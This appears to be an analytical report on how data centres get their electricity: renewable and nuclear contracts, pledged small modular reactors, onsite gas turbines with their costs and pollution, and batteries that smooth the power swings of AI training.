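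Data centres accounted for about 65% of renewable PPAs in the United States over the past five years. Their share is now above 30% in Europe and is about 20% elsewhere. The IEA counts a contract in the year the companies sign it, which may be some time before the wind or solar farm opens.

Spencer and colleagues write in their summary that renewable PPAs equal "almost half the sector's current consumption". In their chapter on procurement, they expect the contracts to equal 50% of commercial data centre demand by 2027, up from less than 20% in 2021. Commercial demand covers only hyperscale and colocation sites, which used 370 of the sector's 485 TWh in 2025.

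Both figures may describe much the same contracts. Almost half of 485 TWh is slightly less than 243 TWh. If commercial demand grows steadily from 370 TWh to the 733 TWh that the IEA projects for 2030, it will be about 486 TWh in 2027, and half of that is also 243 TWh. If the contracts are much the same, the summary's total includes plants that are not yet open but will be by 2027, and the contracts already delivering electricity cover less than half of current use.

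The physical share of renewables is lower still. The IEA expects renewable generation for data centres to grow by more than 200 TWh, to 360 TWh in 2030. That puts it below 160 TWh now, or roughly 30% of the sector's supply. This includes old hydropower dams and other plants that would be running without a contract from a technology company.

### Deals with existing nuclear plants

Nuclear plants run day and night, so their output matches a data centre's demand much better than solar power does. The largest American deals differ greatly in how much new electricity they add.

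| Buyer and supplier | Capacity | Effect on supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Talen Energy, Susquehanna | Up to 1,920 MW | None, the plant was already running |
| Microsoft and Constellation, Three Mile Island Unit 1 | 835 MW | Restarts a closed reactor |
| Google and Constellation | 890 MW | Upgrades existing plants |
| Amazon and Constellation, Calvert Cliffs | 190 MW | Upgrades an existing plant |
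| Meta and Oklo | Up to 1,200 MW | New reactors |
| Meta and TerraPower | About 2,800 MW | Eight new reactors |

In 2024, Constellation agreed to restart Three Mile Island Unit 1, now called Crane, and sell the power to Microsoft. The company had closed the reactor, which is next to the one that partly melted down in 1979, for economic reasons in 2019. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that the federal government has lent $1 billion towards the restart and that Constellation expects to finish the work in 2027. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed its environmental review in September 2026, but Constellation still needed its approval for an exemption and three licence changes.

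The plant also needs capacity on the grid. In June 2026, FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to the plant from another it owns in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). However, Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants around the world, warns that limits on nearby power lines may keep the reactor below full output until after 2030.

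The Susquehanna contract is bigger but adds no new supply. Amazon's cloud division agreed in 2025 to buy up to 1,920 MW from the plant, or 16.8 TWh a year at full output. Customers who previously used that electricity will have to get it from other plants, some of which will burn gas.

The effect of Meta's 20-year contract for the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the plant would otherwise have closed. Global Energy Monitor describes the contract as a way to keep the plant open after state support ends in mid-2027. The contract preserves a whole reactor's output if Clinton would have closed without it, but changes only who can claim the power if another buyer or a new subsidy would have kept the plant open.

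The best evidence that technology companies are adding nuclear capacity comes from two 20-year contracts that Constellation signed in the autumn of 2026. *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) reports that the contracts support almost 1.1 GW of upgrades at existing plants. Replacing or improving equipment can increase a reactor's output without the need to build a new one. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the Google deal at $4.3 billion. Together with the Three Mile Island restart, the upgrades would add about 1.9 GW. If that capacity were available 90% of the time, it would generate 15 TWh a year, about 3% of the electricity data centres used in 2025.

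### The 45 GW of small modular reactors

Small modular reactors (SMRs) are low-output nuclear reactors that developers intend to build largely in factories. The IEA says that the capacity in deals between SMR developers and data centres rose from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. According to the report's summary, the total reached 45 GW by the end of 2025, but according to its chapter on procurement, companies announced the additional 20 GW in January 2026.

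The January date can't be right for the whole increase. Deep Fission, a Californian start-up, announced the largest deal the IEA lists, for 12.5 GW, in October 2025. The IEA's chart of nuclear deals covers January 2025 to January 2026, so the agency probably meant that companies had announced the 20 GW by January 2026.

Deep Fission's announcement of 12.5 GW equals 62.5% of the 20 GW increase. The IEA doesn't publish a breakdown, but it would be hard to reach 20 GW without this deal. Meta's agreements with Oklo and TerraPower and a 500 MW order by Equinix, the colocation company, add up to about 4.5 GW, and most of the other deals in the chart have no stated capacity. Without Deep Fission, the increase would be 7.5 GW and the total 32.5 GW.

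Deep Fission plans to lower reactors of 15 MW each into boreholes a mile deep, so 12.5 GW would require more than 800 reactors and as many boreholes. The deal consists of letters of intent with data centres, industrial parks and co-developers. In a later statement, which raises the total to 18.5 GW, Deep Fission says that the letters are non-binding, contain no commitment to buy electricity and allow either side to withdraw without penalty. The IEA's press release describes the 45 GW as "conditional offtake agreements", which is too strong a term for these letters because such an agreement commits the buyer to purchase power if the developer meets certain conditions.

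Deep Fission is also far from building a power plant. It had hoped to start a chain reaction by July 2026, but by the time of its later statement it had drilled only an exploratory borehole and had not shown that it could drill one wide enough for a reactor. It plans to apply for a commercial licence in the first half of 2027, yet aims to begin commercial operation in 2027 or 2028. World Nuclear News' *Deep Fission and Endeavour announce strategic partnership*, which covers its previous 2 GW deal with a data centre developer, gave a later date, 2029.

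Several other deals in the IEA's chart are memorandums of understanding, which usually commit the parties to little more than further talks. Meta's agreements are more substantial because the company has the money and needs the power, but they still depend on reactors that no one has yet operated commercially.

### The first reactors in late 2026

American developers brought four test reactors to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by a federal deadline of 4 July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). A fifth reactor, Oklo's, followed in August, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026), but it is a test for making medical and industrial isotopes, not generating power.

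Criticality is an early step. At least two of the five reactors, built by Aalo and Valar, reached it at "zero power", which POWER Magazine describes as essentially no measurable energy output. These tests confirm that the core behaves as its designers calculated, but not that the plant can make electricity reliably for years or at what cost. Aalo plans to supply an onsite data centre from a 10 MW reactor in 2027. Antares, another of the five developers, was still taking its electricity-producing design through federal review in late October, according to *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* (Patel, 2026).

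TerraPower is further ahead with a full-size plant. In April 2026 it began building its first Natrium reactor, the design in Meta's deal, at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The 345 MW reactor uses liquid sodium as a coolant and stores heat in molten salt. It is the first commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water to receive an NRC construction permit.

The main contractor, Bechtel, withdrew in September before the next phase of the work (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). TerraPower had named no replacement by 13 October, and the withdrawal has left plans to house up to 1,600 construction workers uncertain (Meadows, *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo*, 2026). TerraPower still expects the plant to enter service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026), which leaves little time to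 build eight more for Meta before the early 2030s.

The IEA expects the first commercial small modular reactors (SMRs) around 2030. If all 45 GW covered by the SMR deals ran 90% of the time, they would generate about 355 TWh a year, three times as much as the agency expects data centres to get from all nuclear plants in 2030. Its projection therefore includes almost no electricity from the SMR deals this decade.

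### Geothermal agreements

Geothermal plants also run day and night, using heat from underground. Conventional plants need hot water or steam that flows naturally through the rock. Developers of next-generation plants use drilling techniques from the oil and gas industry to reach hot rock where little water flows, which would let them build in many more places.

Google signed a PPA with Ormat Technologies in 2026 for up to 150 MW of new geothermal capacity, and Meta has one with Sage Geosystems for up to 150 MW of next-generation geothermal capacity. At full output, the two would supply 2.6 TWh a year, about 0.5% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. The contracts matter mainly because they give a young industry its first large customers, and a developer that has built one plant can show lenders what the next will cost.

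### The expected supply in 2030

The IEA projects that power plants will generate more than 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030, about twice as much as now. This is more than the 945 TWh the data centres will use, because it includes power plants' own use and grid losses.

| Source | Now (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Share in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renewables | Less than 160 | 360 | More than a third |
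| Natural gas | Less than 170 | About 340 | Around 30% |
| Coal | – | About 200 | About 20% |
| Nuclear | About 75 | Nearly 120 | About 12% |

Gas and coal together would supply about 540 TWh, slightly more than half of data centres' electricity. Most of the coal power would be in China, while gas would grow most in the United States, partly through plants that developers build beside their data centres. Renewables would provide the largest share of the growth, followed closely by gas. The sector could therefore still get most of its electricity from fossil fuels, even with renewable contracts equal to half of its commercial demand.

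### Whether AI is an "energy maker"

Birol, the IEA's director, calls AI an "energy taker" that is also becoming an "energy maker". Data centres without their own power plants produce no electricity, so for them the claim depends on whether their contracts cause other companies to build plants and develop technologies that would otherwise not exist.

The case that these contracts lead to new generation is strongest for wind and solar power. The contracts signed in 2025 cover electricity equal to nearly 60% of that year's 69 TWh rise in data centre use, and a long contract with a rich buyer makes a new project much easier to finance. Some of these farms would have found other customers, particularly where wind and solar are already the cheapest source of new power, but the contract records don't show how many.

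Critics object that an operator can match its electricity use with clean power purchases on paper without changing what its data centres run on. The objection is fair for Susquehanna, where Amazon bought power from a plant that was already running, but not for Three Mile Island, where a closed reactor should return to service. It also matters less for a first-of-a-kind geothermal plant or reactor, whose main benefit may be to make later ones cheaper.

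The IEA's figures indicate that AI still mostly uses electricity supply rather than adding to it. Data centre use is expected to rise by 460 TWh between 2025 and 2030, while the restart, the reactor upgrades and the two geothermal deals would together supply less than 18 TWh a year. The 45 GW of SMRs could change this in the 2030s, but only if buyers turn their letters and memorandums into contracts that oblige them to pay for the electricity.

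## Gas power plants built at data centres

Some developers build power plants beside their data centres because a contract with a distant wind farm or reactor does not shorten the wait for a grid connection. Nearly all of these plants are in the United States, and nearly all run on natural gas. The industry calls this "behind-the-meter" power because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. It usually costs more than grid power. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) cites a BNEF analyst who says speed is the main motive.

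Some of these plants are permanent and supply data centres that will never connect to the grid. Others supply a data centre until the utility connects it, then serve as backup. A hybrid site uses its own plant and the grid together. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a hypothetical hybrid site that needs 1,000 MW, has 1,200 MW of generators and is allowed to draw at most 250 MW from the grid. If all its generators stopped, it would have to cut its use by 750 MW or find that power elsewhere.

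The most efficient gas plants use the exhaust heat of a large turbine to drive a second one, but manufacturers have sold most of the large turbines years in advance, so developers use whatever generating equipment is available. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* lists generators on semi-trailers, turbines derived from aircraft engines, refurbished industrial machines and engines from a company that normally supplies cruise ships.

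### The Tennessee site

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the first large data centre to run mainly on its own gas turbines. The data centre, Colossus 1, opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024. According to Spencer and colleagues, xAI installed more than 400 MW of turbines there in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection came into service, with 150 MW of batteries as backup.

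The site has since become a hybrid, with 300 MW of grid power and about 198 MW of turbines, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a mid-2026 profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks power projects. xAI has also built a second data centre, Colossus 2, with about 1,300 MW of turbines and no grid supply. The company's onsite generating capacity has therefore more than tripled, although its first plant shrank as planned.

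Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Holbrook and colleagues explain that this made Mississippi regulators responsible for the air permit, and that they let "temporary" turbines run for up to 12 months without one. In March 2026 the regulators approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

### Satellite images of 63 plants

The IEA examined satellite images of 63 plants, which accounted for 50 GW of a pipeline of more than 75 GW, to find out how many projects were more than announcements. It sorted the capacity by construction stage in February 2025 and again a year later.

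| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 | GW in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction not started | Nearly 90% | 75% | 37.5 |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% | 5 |
| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Completed | 5% | 5% | 2.5 |

Capacity with work under way tripled from 3.5 to 10.5 GW, but reported completed capacity showed no growth. The figures are given in whole percentages of the total, and one percentage point is 500 MW, so small additions do not show up. For example, the 132 MW plant that Vantage Data Centers finished in Virginia in September 2025 is 0.3% of the total.

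Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading* reports that Global Energy Monitor counted 4 GW of gas power projects at data centres in early 2025 and 97 GW in January 2026. A large share was unbuilt, but as in the Texas connection queue, most projects were too new for this to show that they were failing.

The images don't show whether a developer has a tenant, a gas contract or an air permit. The IEA's team also couldn't track about a third of the pipeline. Those projects were probably less advanced, since an early proposal may have no exact location.

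### The size of the pipeline

The IEA's report gives the pipeline of gas plants at data centres as "more than 75 GW" in one chapter and "over 100 GW" in another. The smaller figure is the sum of 5.6 GW under construction and more than 70 GW in development. Including a further 21 GW of proposals raises the total to about 97 GW, the same as Global Energy Monitor's January count. That count appears to cover only the United States. Adding the IEA's 13 GW for other countries makes about 110 GW, which would explain the "over 100 GW" figure.

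Later counts differ even more. Martos (2026), who manages Global Energy Monitor's gas plant tracker, found that the American pipeline had roughly doubled by mid-2026. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives BNEF's worldwide count.

| Source and date | Area | Operating (GW) | Under construction (GW) | Total planned (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
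| Spencer and colleagues, early 2026 | Apparently US | – | 5.6 | About 97 |
| Bloomberg, March 2026 | World | 2 | 7.5 | 114 |
| Thomas, June 2026 | US | 2 | 1.1 | About 90, including operating plants |
| Martos, August 2026 | US | – | 16.9 | 189 |
| Newsroom America, November 2026 | US | 4.9 | 15.8 | Over 115 |

Martos includes plants that mainly serve data centres without being behind the meter, which helps to explain the 189 GW. The June and November rows both come from Cleanview, which Thomas runs, but they aren't directly comparable. Thomas (2026) says in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, which would bring it to between 4 and 5 GW, not 15.8 GW. Cleanview changed its tracking method in October, which probably explains part of the increase.

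More than half of the data centre projects in Martos's count have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year. Human Progress reports an estimate by Thomas that about 30% of proposed American gas projects reached operation. At that rate, 189 GW of proposals would result in about 57 GW of operating plants, though not necessarily by 2030.

The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas capacity worldwide by 2030. Because developers install spare generators, this capacity would supply only 9 to 20 GW of demand. In the United States, onsite projects would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity. DiChristopher and Staines (2026), of S&P Global, report a higher forecast of 22 to 32 GW served by plants beside data centres.

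The lower end of the IEA's range, 15 GW, now looks too low. The United States alone has 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, or nearly 21 GW combined. Completing these plants could take the total past 15 GW even if no others start construction, unless Cleanview counts whole projects as under construction when only the first phase has started.

### How many turbines a gigawatt needs

Data centre operators typically aim to have power for 99.999% to 99.9999% of the year, which allows about five minutes of outage a year at the lower target and 32 seconds at the higher. An individual turbine is available for only 85% to 95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance, so a site without a grid connection needs spare turbines beyond those that would meet its peak demand. The IEA calls this extra capacity overbuild.

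Suppose a data centre needs 1 GW and buys turbines of 100 MW each. It needs ten running at any moment. If each turbine is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that exactly k of n turbines are available is

C(n, k) × 0.95^k × 0.05^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k turbines from n. This is the binomial formula, which also gives the chance of a certain number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

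With fifteen turbines, the site runs short when nine or fewer are available. The chance of exactly nine is

C(15, 9) × 0.95^9 × 0.05^6 = 5,005 × 0.630 × 0.0000000156 = 0.0000493.

Adding the chances of eight, seven and so on down to none raises the probability to 0.0000528. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the site would be short of power for about 28 minutes a year.

| 100 MW turbines | Installed capacity (GW) | Time short of power per year |
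| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0 | 146 days |
| 13 | 1.3 | 27 hours |
| 14 | 1.4 | 3.7 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 | 3 minutes |
| 17 | 1.7 | 20 seconds |

Sixteen turbines would meet the 99.999% target and seventeen the 99.9999% target. The IEA gives a capacity range of 1.3 to 1.7 GW or more, and the lower end fits smaller turbines and a less demanding target. If the 1.3 GW comes from 26 turbines of 50 MW each, the shortfall is about two hours a year, which is no worse than on many grids. With larger turbines it is 27 hours, because each breakdown removes more power.

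If turbines are available 85% of the time instead of 95%, more spare capacity is needed. By the same calculation, keeping the shortfall to about five minutes then takes 21 turbines of 100 MW, 31% more than at 95%. This increase is within the IEA's estimate of 25% to 45%.

In some ways the binomial calculation is too pessimistic. Operators can schedule maintenance so that only one turbine is out at a time, and a data centre doesn't always draw its full 1 GW. Diesel generators can also cover a shortfall, as they do at sites with a grid connection.

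But the calculation omits any failure that stops all the turbines at once. If they share one gas pipeline and it delivers gas 99.9% of the time, the site has no gas for almost nine hours a year, however many turbines it has. Spencer and colleagues suggest turbines that can also burn liquid fuel stored on site, or extra diesel backup.

The Virginia plant had such a failure in July 2026. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that its gas turbines were offline for 24 hours. If each of its eight turbines were available 95% of the time and failed independently, all eight would be offline together for about a thousandth of a second a year. The outage therefore almost certainly had a common cause, though Vantage publicly described it only as a power failure. The diesel generators took over, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Sterling Resident Says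 Data Center’s Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution*.

### What the electricity costs

Spencer and colleagues calculate a levelised cost, which spreads the cost of building and running a plant over all the electricity it supplies. At 85% availability, onsite gas power in the United States costs roughly $180 to $220 per MWh. In some states, including Texas and Louisiana, large industrial customers pay as little as $60 per MWh for grid power. Even at 95% availability, onsite power would cost more than grid power in much of the country.

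The calculation assumes gas at about $4 per million British thermal units, turbines that turn 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, a 7% cost of capital and average demand of 70% of the peak. Turbines cost from $1,450 per kilowatt for the largest to $2,500 per kilowatt for the smallest, plus $20 per kilowatt a year for operation and maintenance.

The IEA's listed assumptions don't include a payback period, which greatly affects the cost per MWh. The 21 turbines in the example above would cost $4.2 billion at $2,000 per kilowatt. Spread over 20 years, the capital cost plus maintenance comes to about $440 million a year, or $72 for each of the 6.13 million MWh that the site uses. Gas adds $34, for a total of $106, far below the IEA's range. If the developer has to recover the capital cost in five or six years, the total is between $185 and $208. The IEA may therefore have assumed a short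 payback period, which would suit a plant meant to supply power only until a grid connection is ready, or included costs that it doesn't list.

The same method gives about $89 for sixteen turbines at 95% availability over 20 years, which is still more than $60. Onsite power therefore costs more than cheap grid power in every version of the calculation, but not necessarily three times as much.

In Europe, gas cost about three times as much as in the United States in 2025. The IEA estimates that onsite power there costs $190 to $300 per MWh, compared with an average of $150 for industrial customers on the grid. Europe's higher costs are a key reason nearly all the projects are in the United States.

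### Whether speed justifies the cost

Developers reply that waiting costs them more than expensive power. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. If onsite power costs $200 per MWh and grid power $60, the extra cost for a 1 GW site is

($200 − $60) × 6.13 million MWh = about $860 million a year.

The extra cost of a year of more expensive power is thus about one month's revenue. But revenue overstates the gain from opening early, because the developer must also pay for chips and staff, which it could postpone by waiting. If a fifth of revenue remains after all other costs, opening a year early brings in $2 billion to $2.4 billion, more than twice the extra cost of power. The developer would break even if 7% to 9% of revenue remained.

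The reply is therefore convincing for plants used only until a grid connection arrives, but weaker for permanent plants, because the developer keeps paying the higher price after the grid connection would have arrived. With the same margin, opening three years early is worth $6 billion to $7.2 billion. An extra cost of $860 million a year would use up that gain in seven or eight years. If onsite power costs only $106 per MWh, it would take more than 20 years.

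Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. They say that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt, enough to pay for the plant in 20 days. That revenue can't be typical. AI-focused data centres drew an average of about 18 GW in 2025, which would have brought in $1.8 trillion at that rate, far more than the AI industry earned.

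Both calculations also assume that the onsite plant is ready before the grid connection. Spencer and colleagues doubt this because of the wait for turbines, complicated permits and full pipelines in some regions. Developers can partly avoid the wait for turbines by buying piston engines, which are quicker to make. Martos found that the engine capacity planned for data centres more than tripled to 45 GW in the first half of 2026.

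### Projects finished and delayed in 2026

Vantage's plant in Virginia shows that a small gas plant can power a data centre until it connects to the grid. The local utility's backlog meant a wait of up to seven years for a connection, according to Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*. Vantage applied for the plant's air permit in May 2022, began construction in April 2023 and finished in September 2025. Even this took more than three years, whereas developers can build a data centre in one to two. Vantage still intends to connect to the grid but has given no date.

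Larger plants are now starting up. Four sites with about 2 GW were operating in June 2026, three-quarters of it xAI's, and the later count of 4.9 GW suggests that others have opened since. In September Holbrook and colleagues expected OpenAI to open a site in Shackelford County, Texas, "imminently". It would have 1.4 GW of computing equipment and more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or at least 2.1 GW in total. If cooling and other overheads bring the site's demand to 1.7 GW, the overbuild is about 25%. That is below the IEA's lowest figure, as expected with such small units.

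Other projects have stalled. Fermi America describes its Project Matador as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported in June that satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months. The company couldn't raise the money to build because it had no tenant.

Air permits and pipelines have delayed Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. American regulators apply stricter rules to a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year if it ran constantly, and the threshold is lower in areas with dirty air. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even with good pollution controls, a gas plant of about 259 MW, well below gigawatt scale, could emit 250 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

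Project Jupiter's developer split its turbines into two plants and asked regulators to cap each plant's emissions just below 250 tons, although one of them could have emitted 521 tons. Regulators rejected the original caps as too close to the limit to enforce, and more than 7,000 public comments followed. In April 2026 the developer switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, and cut expected emissions by about 92%.

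The new design still needs gas, so pipeline problems can delay a plant meant to avoid the wait for a grid connection. In July New Mexico's land commissioner rejected the pipeline, and in August the state's supreme court suspended the air permit proceedings. Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 at the earliest and full power in mid-2028.

### Local air pollution and carbon emissions

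Power plants at data centres can be much closer to homes than conventional power plants. In Virginia, the nearest residents live a few hundred feet from Vantage's turbines. A study for a local environmental group estimated the health damage from the site at $53 million to $99 million a year. This is an upper limit, because the study assumed that the turbines and diesel generators emit as much as the permit allows. Vantage says they emit far less.

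The civil rights organisation NAACP (2026) alleges that xAI installed and ran 27 turbines in Southaven without permits between August and December 2025. The US Environmental Protection Agency repeated in January 2026 that such turbines need permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit on 30 October, rejecting xAI's argument that the turbines were "mobile sources". The judge has not ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

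Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports alleged emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 20 times the 250-ton limit. Actual emissions would be lower if that figure assumes the turbines run constantly. University of Tennessee researchers found a 79% rise in peak nitrogen dioxide near the first Memphis site, according to Particle.news' *xAI Files Plan for 88-Acre Solar Farm Next to Memphis Colossus*. Peak levels also depend on weather and traffic, so the rise alone doesn't show how much of the pollution came from the turbines.

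Onsite plants also emit more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than the American grid, which gets about 40% of its electricity from nuclear and renewable sources. BNEF estimates that all the planned onsite gas plants in the United States would emit 345 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, which is 152 million tonnes (79%) more than if the data centres used grid power. This is consistent with the range in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026). If developers completed only 30% of the planned capacity, the extra emissions would be about 46 million tonnes a year.

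## Rapid power swings, batteries and flexible operation

Power plants can follow gradual changes in a city's demand, but a data centre that trains AI models can change its draw by tens of megawatts in less than a second. Equipment such as batteries has to absorb these swings before they reach a generator, whether the generator is on site or elsewhere on the grid. The batteries that developers install could also let a data centre take less grid power when supply is tight, which might shorten its wait for a connection.

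### Why demand jumps

To train a large model, developers divide the data among thousands of accelerator chips. Each chip processes its share and works out how the model's parameters should change. All the chips then pause to combine their results before any starts the next round. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that a chip can draw nearly its maximum power while it calculates and little more than its idle power while it exchanges results. A round can last from less than a second to tens of seconds.

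The size of the swing depends on the chips working in step. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power draw of an Nvidia H100 falls by 80% almost instantly when it stops calculating. If 50,000 newer chips rated at 1 kW did the same together, demand would fall by 40 MW. If each chip instead switched at random and spent half its time in each state, the typical variation would be

0.4 kW × √50,000 = 89 kW,

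because most of the ups and downs would cancel out. Developers can let chips update the model at different times, but Choukse and colleagues say that this can make training less accurate.

Spencer and colleagues cite a case in which one block of an AI training data centre increased its demand from 6 to 30 MW in 0.25 seconds. A typical gas turbine derived from an aircraft engine takes about five minutes to reach full output after starting. Once running, it can change its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 30 MW turbine would take 96 seconds to go from 6 to 30 MW. Matching the quarter-second jump at that rate would require about 11.5 GW of turbines already running. A large grid has that much generation, but a plant built for a single data centre does not.

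### Effects on turbines and the grid

When demand jumps, generators slow down slightly until they receive more fuel or steam, and when it drops they speed up. A large grid can easily absorb a single 24 MW jump. Power fluctuations that repeat at a steady rhythm are more dangerous because they can match a natural frequency of the equipment and build up, the way well-timed pushes send a child's swing higher. Choukse and colleagues list three frequency ranges of concern.

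| Swings per second | What can resonate |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 1 | Long power lines between distant parts of a grid |
| 1 to 2.5 | Generators in the same plant or in neighbouring ones |
| 7 to more than 100 | The shafts that connect turbines to generators |

Most of the variation measured in a real training job was between 0.2 and 3 swings per second. This overlaps with the first two ranges but not the third, so the most direct risk is to grid stability. Turbine shafts are also at risk, because an abrupt change in power contains faster vibrations too. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) puts the danger to shafts at 5 to 55 swings per second. Repeated twisting causes metal fatigue, which shortens a shaft's life and can eventually break it.

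Siemens Energy says a generator on a weak grid can experience two to three times as much fluctuation as the same machine on a strong one. The company sells equipment that smooths these swings, so it benefits if customers take the risk seriously. But Microsoft and OpenAI, which would have to pay for such equipment, describe the same mechanism.

The evidence of damage comes mainly from calculations. *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (2026) uses standard test grids to calculate how much a data centre's demand can vary before it wears out nearby steam and gas turbines. *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations* (2026) examines the same risk for hydropower. The closest real precedent that Choukse and colleagues give is a faulty gas-fired unit in Florida, which caused power oscillations in January 2019 that continued until operators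 disconnected it. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but the unit's own swings were about 200 MW, and the largest training jobs could produce bigger swings.

Closer to the site, rapid swings can make the voltage fluctuate and lights flicker. Data centres can also disturb the grid by switching off. *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) describes two events in Northern Virginia in which dozens of data centres disconnected at once. Demand fell by 1,500 MW in July 2024 and by 1,800 MW in February 2025, equivalent to suddenly adding one or two large power plants to the grid. Uncoordinated protection equipment inside the buildings caused both events, so smoothing the power used for training would not have prevented them.

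Some utilities limit how fast a site's demand can change and how much it can vary at the dangerous frequencies. These rules are still patchy, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Power System Implications of Operating Large Loads* (2025) found few technical standards in US states for enforcing limits on the rate of change.

### Denser racks and 800-volt direct current

The swings are growing partly because each rack draws more power. Spencer and colleagues put a rack's power draw at about 13 kW for Nvidia's 2020 chips, 130 kW for the current Blackwell generation and 600 kW for the announced Rubin generation. The IEA compares 600 kW with the peak demand of 65 households. The same power would meet the average demand of about 600 households over a year, because homes rarely draw their peak power.

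The 2020 figure of 13 kW is probably too low. That rack held 32 chips rated at 400 W each, or 12.8 kW in total, which leaves almost nothing for the processors, storage and network equipment that the figure is supposed to include. In a Blackwell rack, the 72 chips, rated at 1 kW each, account for 55% of the power. If the share was the same in 2020, that rack would have drawn about 23 kW, and power per rack would have risen nearly sixfold since then, not tenfold.

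Delivering 600 kW to one rack requires either a very large current or a higher voltage. Power equals voltage times current, so at 400 volts the rack needs 1,500 amperes and at 800 volts it needs 750. The heat lost in a cable is

loss = current² × resistance.

Halving the current cuts the loss in a cable to a quarter. A designer who accepts the original loss can use a cable with four times the resistance, and so a quarter of the copper. The saving is smaller if the cable has to be thicker than that to prevent overheating.

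Many data centres distribute alternating current at about 400 volts, then convert it to the direct current that chips use. Converting the supply to direct current once, near the grid connection, and distributing it at 800 volts removes some conversion steps and their losses, and saves space. Spencer and colleagues say that without such a change, the power equipment for very dense racks would take up as much room as the computers. They expect many sites to keep the older system because only the densest racks need the new one.

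The new equipment depends heavily on China. China supplies 99% of the world's refined gallium, used in chips that step the voltage down for the servers. It also supplies about half of the world's silicon carbide electronics, which convert the grid's alternating current, and has about 99% of the manufacturing capacity for the most common type of grid battery. Sodium-ion batteries would not reduce this dependence, because nearly all the factories that make them are in China too. The IEA says trade restrictions have already affected both batteries and critical minerals for power electronics. How quickly a cut-off would stop construction depends on stocks and on whether designers can use other materials, as well as on market share.

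### How storage divides the work

Frequent charging and discharging wears out batteries, so capacitors handle the fastest power swings. They store only small amounts of energy but release it almost instantly.

| Timescale | Equipment | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Milliseconds | Capacitors | Absorb the sharp edges of each swing |
| Seconds to minutes | Batteries in racks and uninterruptible power supplies | Smooth training cycles and cover the start of an outage |
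| Minutes to hours | Large battery systems | Give generators time to respond and reduce grid demand at peak times |

*EasyRider* combines the first two in a power supply for a single rack. In its tests, power changes that took milliseconds inside the rack reached the grid gradually, over 30 seconds or more.

Smoothing requires a lot of power but little energy. In the jump from 6 to 30 MW, suppose a 30 MW turbine raises its output steadily over 96 seconds while a battery supplies the difference. The battery has to deliver 24 MW at first and then less and less, so the energy it supplies is

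½ × 24 MW × 96 seconds = 0.32 MWh.

Replacing 24 MW of grid power for four hours would take 96 MWh, 300 times as much. A battery installed only to smooth training cycles would therefore do little to reduce a site's demand on a hot afternoon.

Large batteries also have to react quickly enough. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes designing controls for this as an open challenge.

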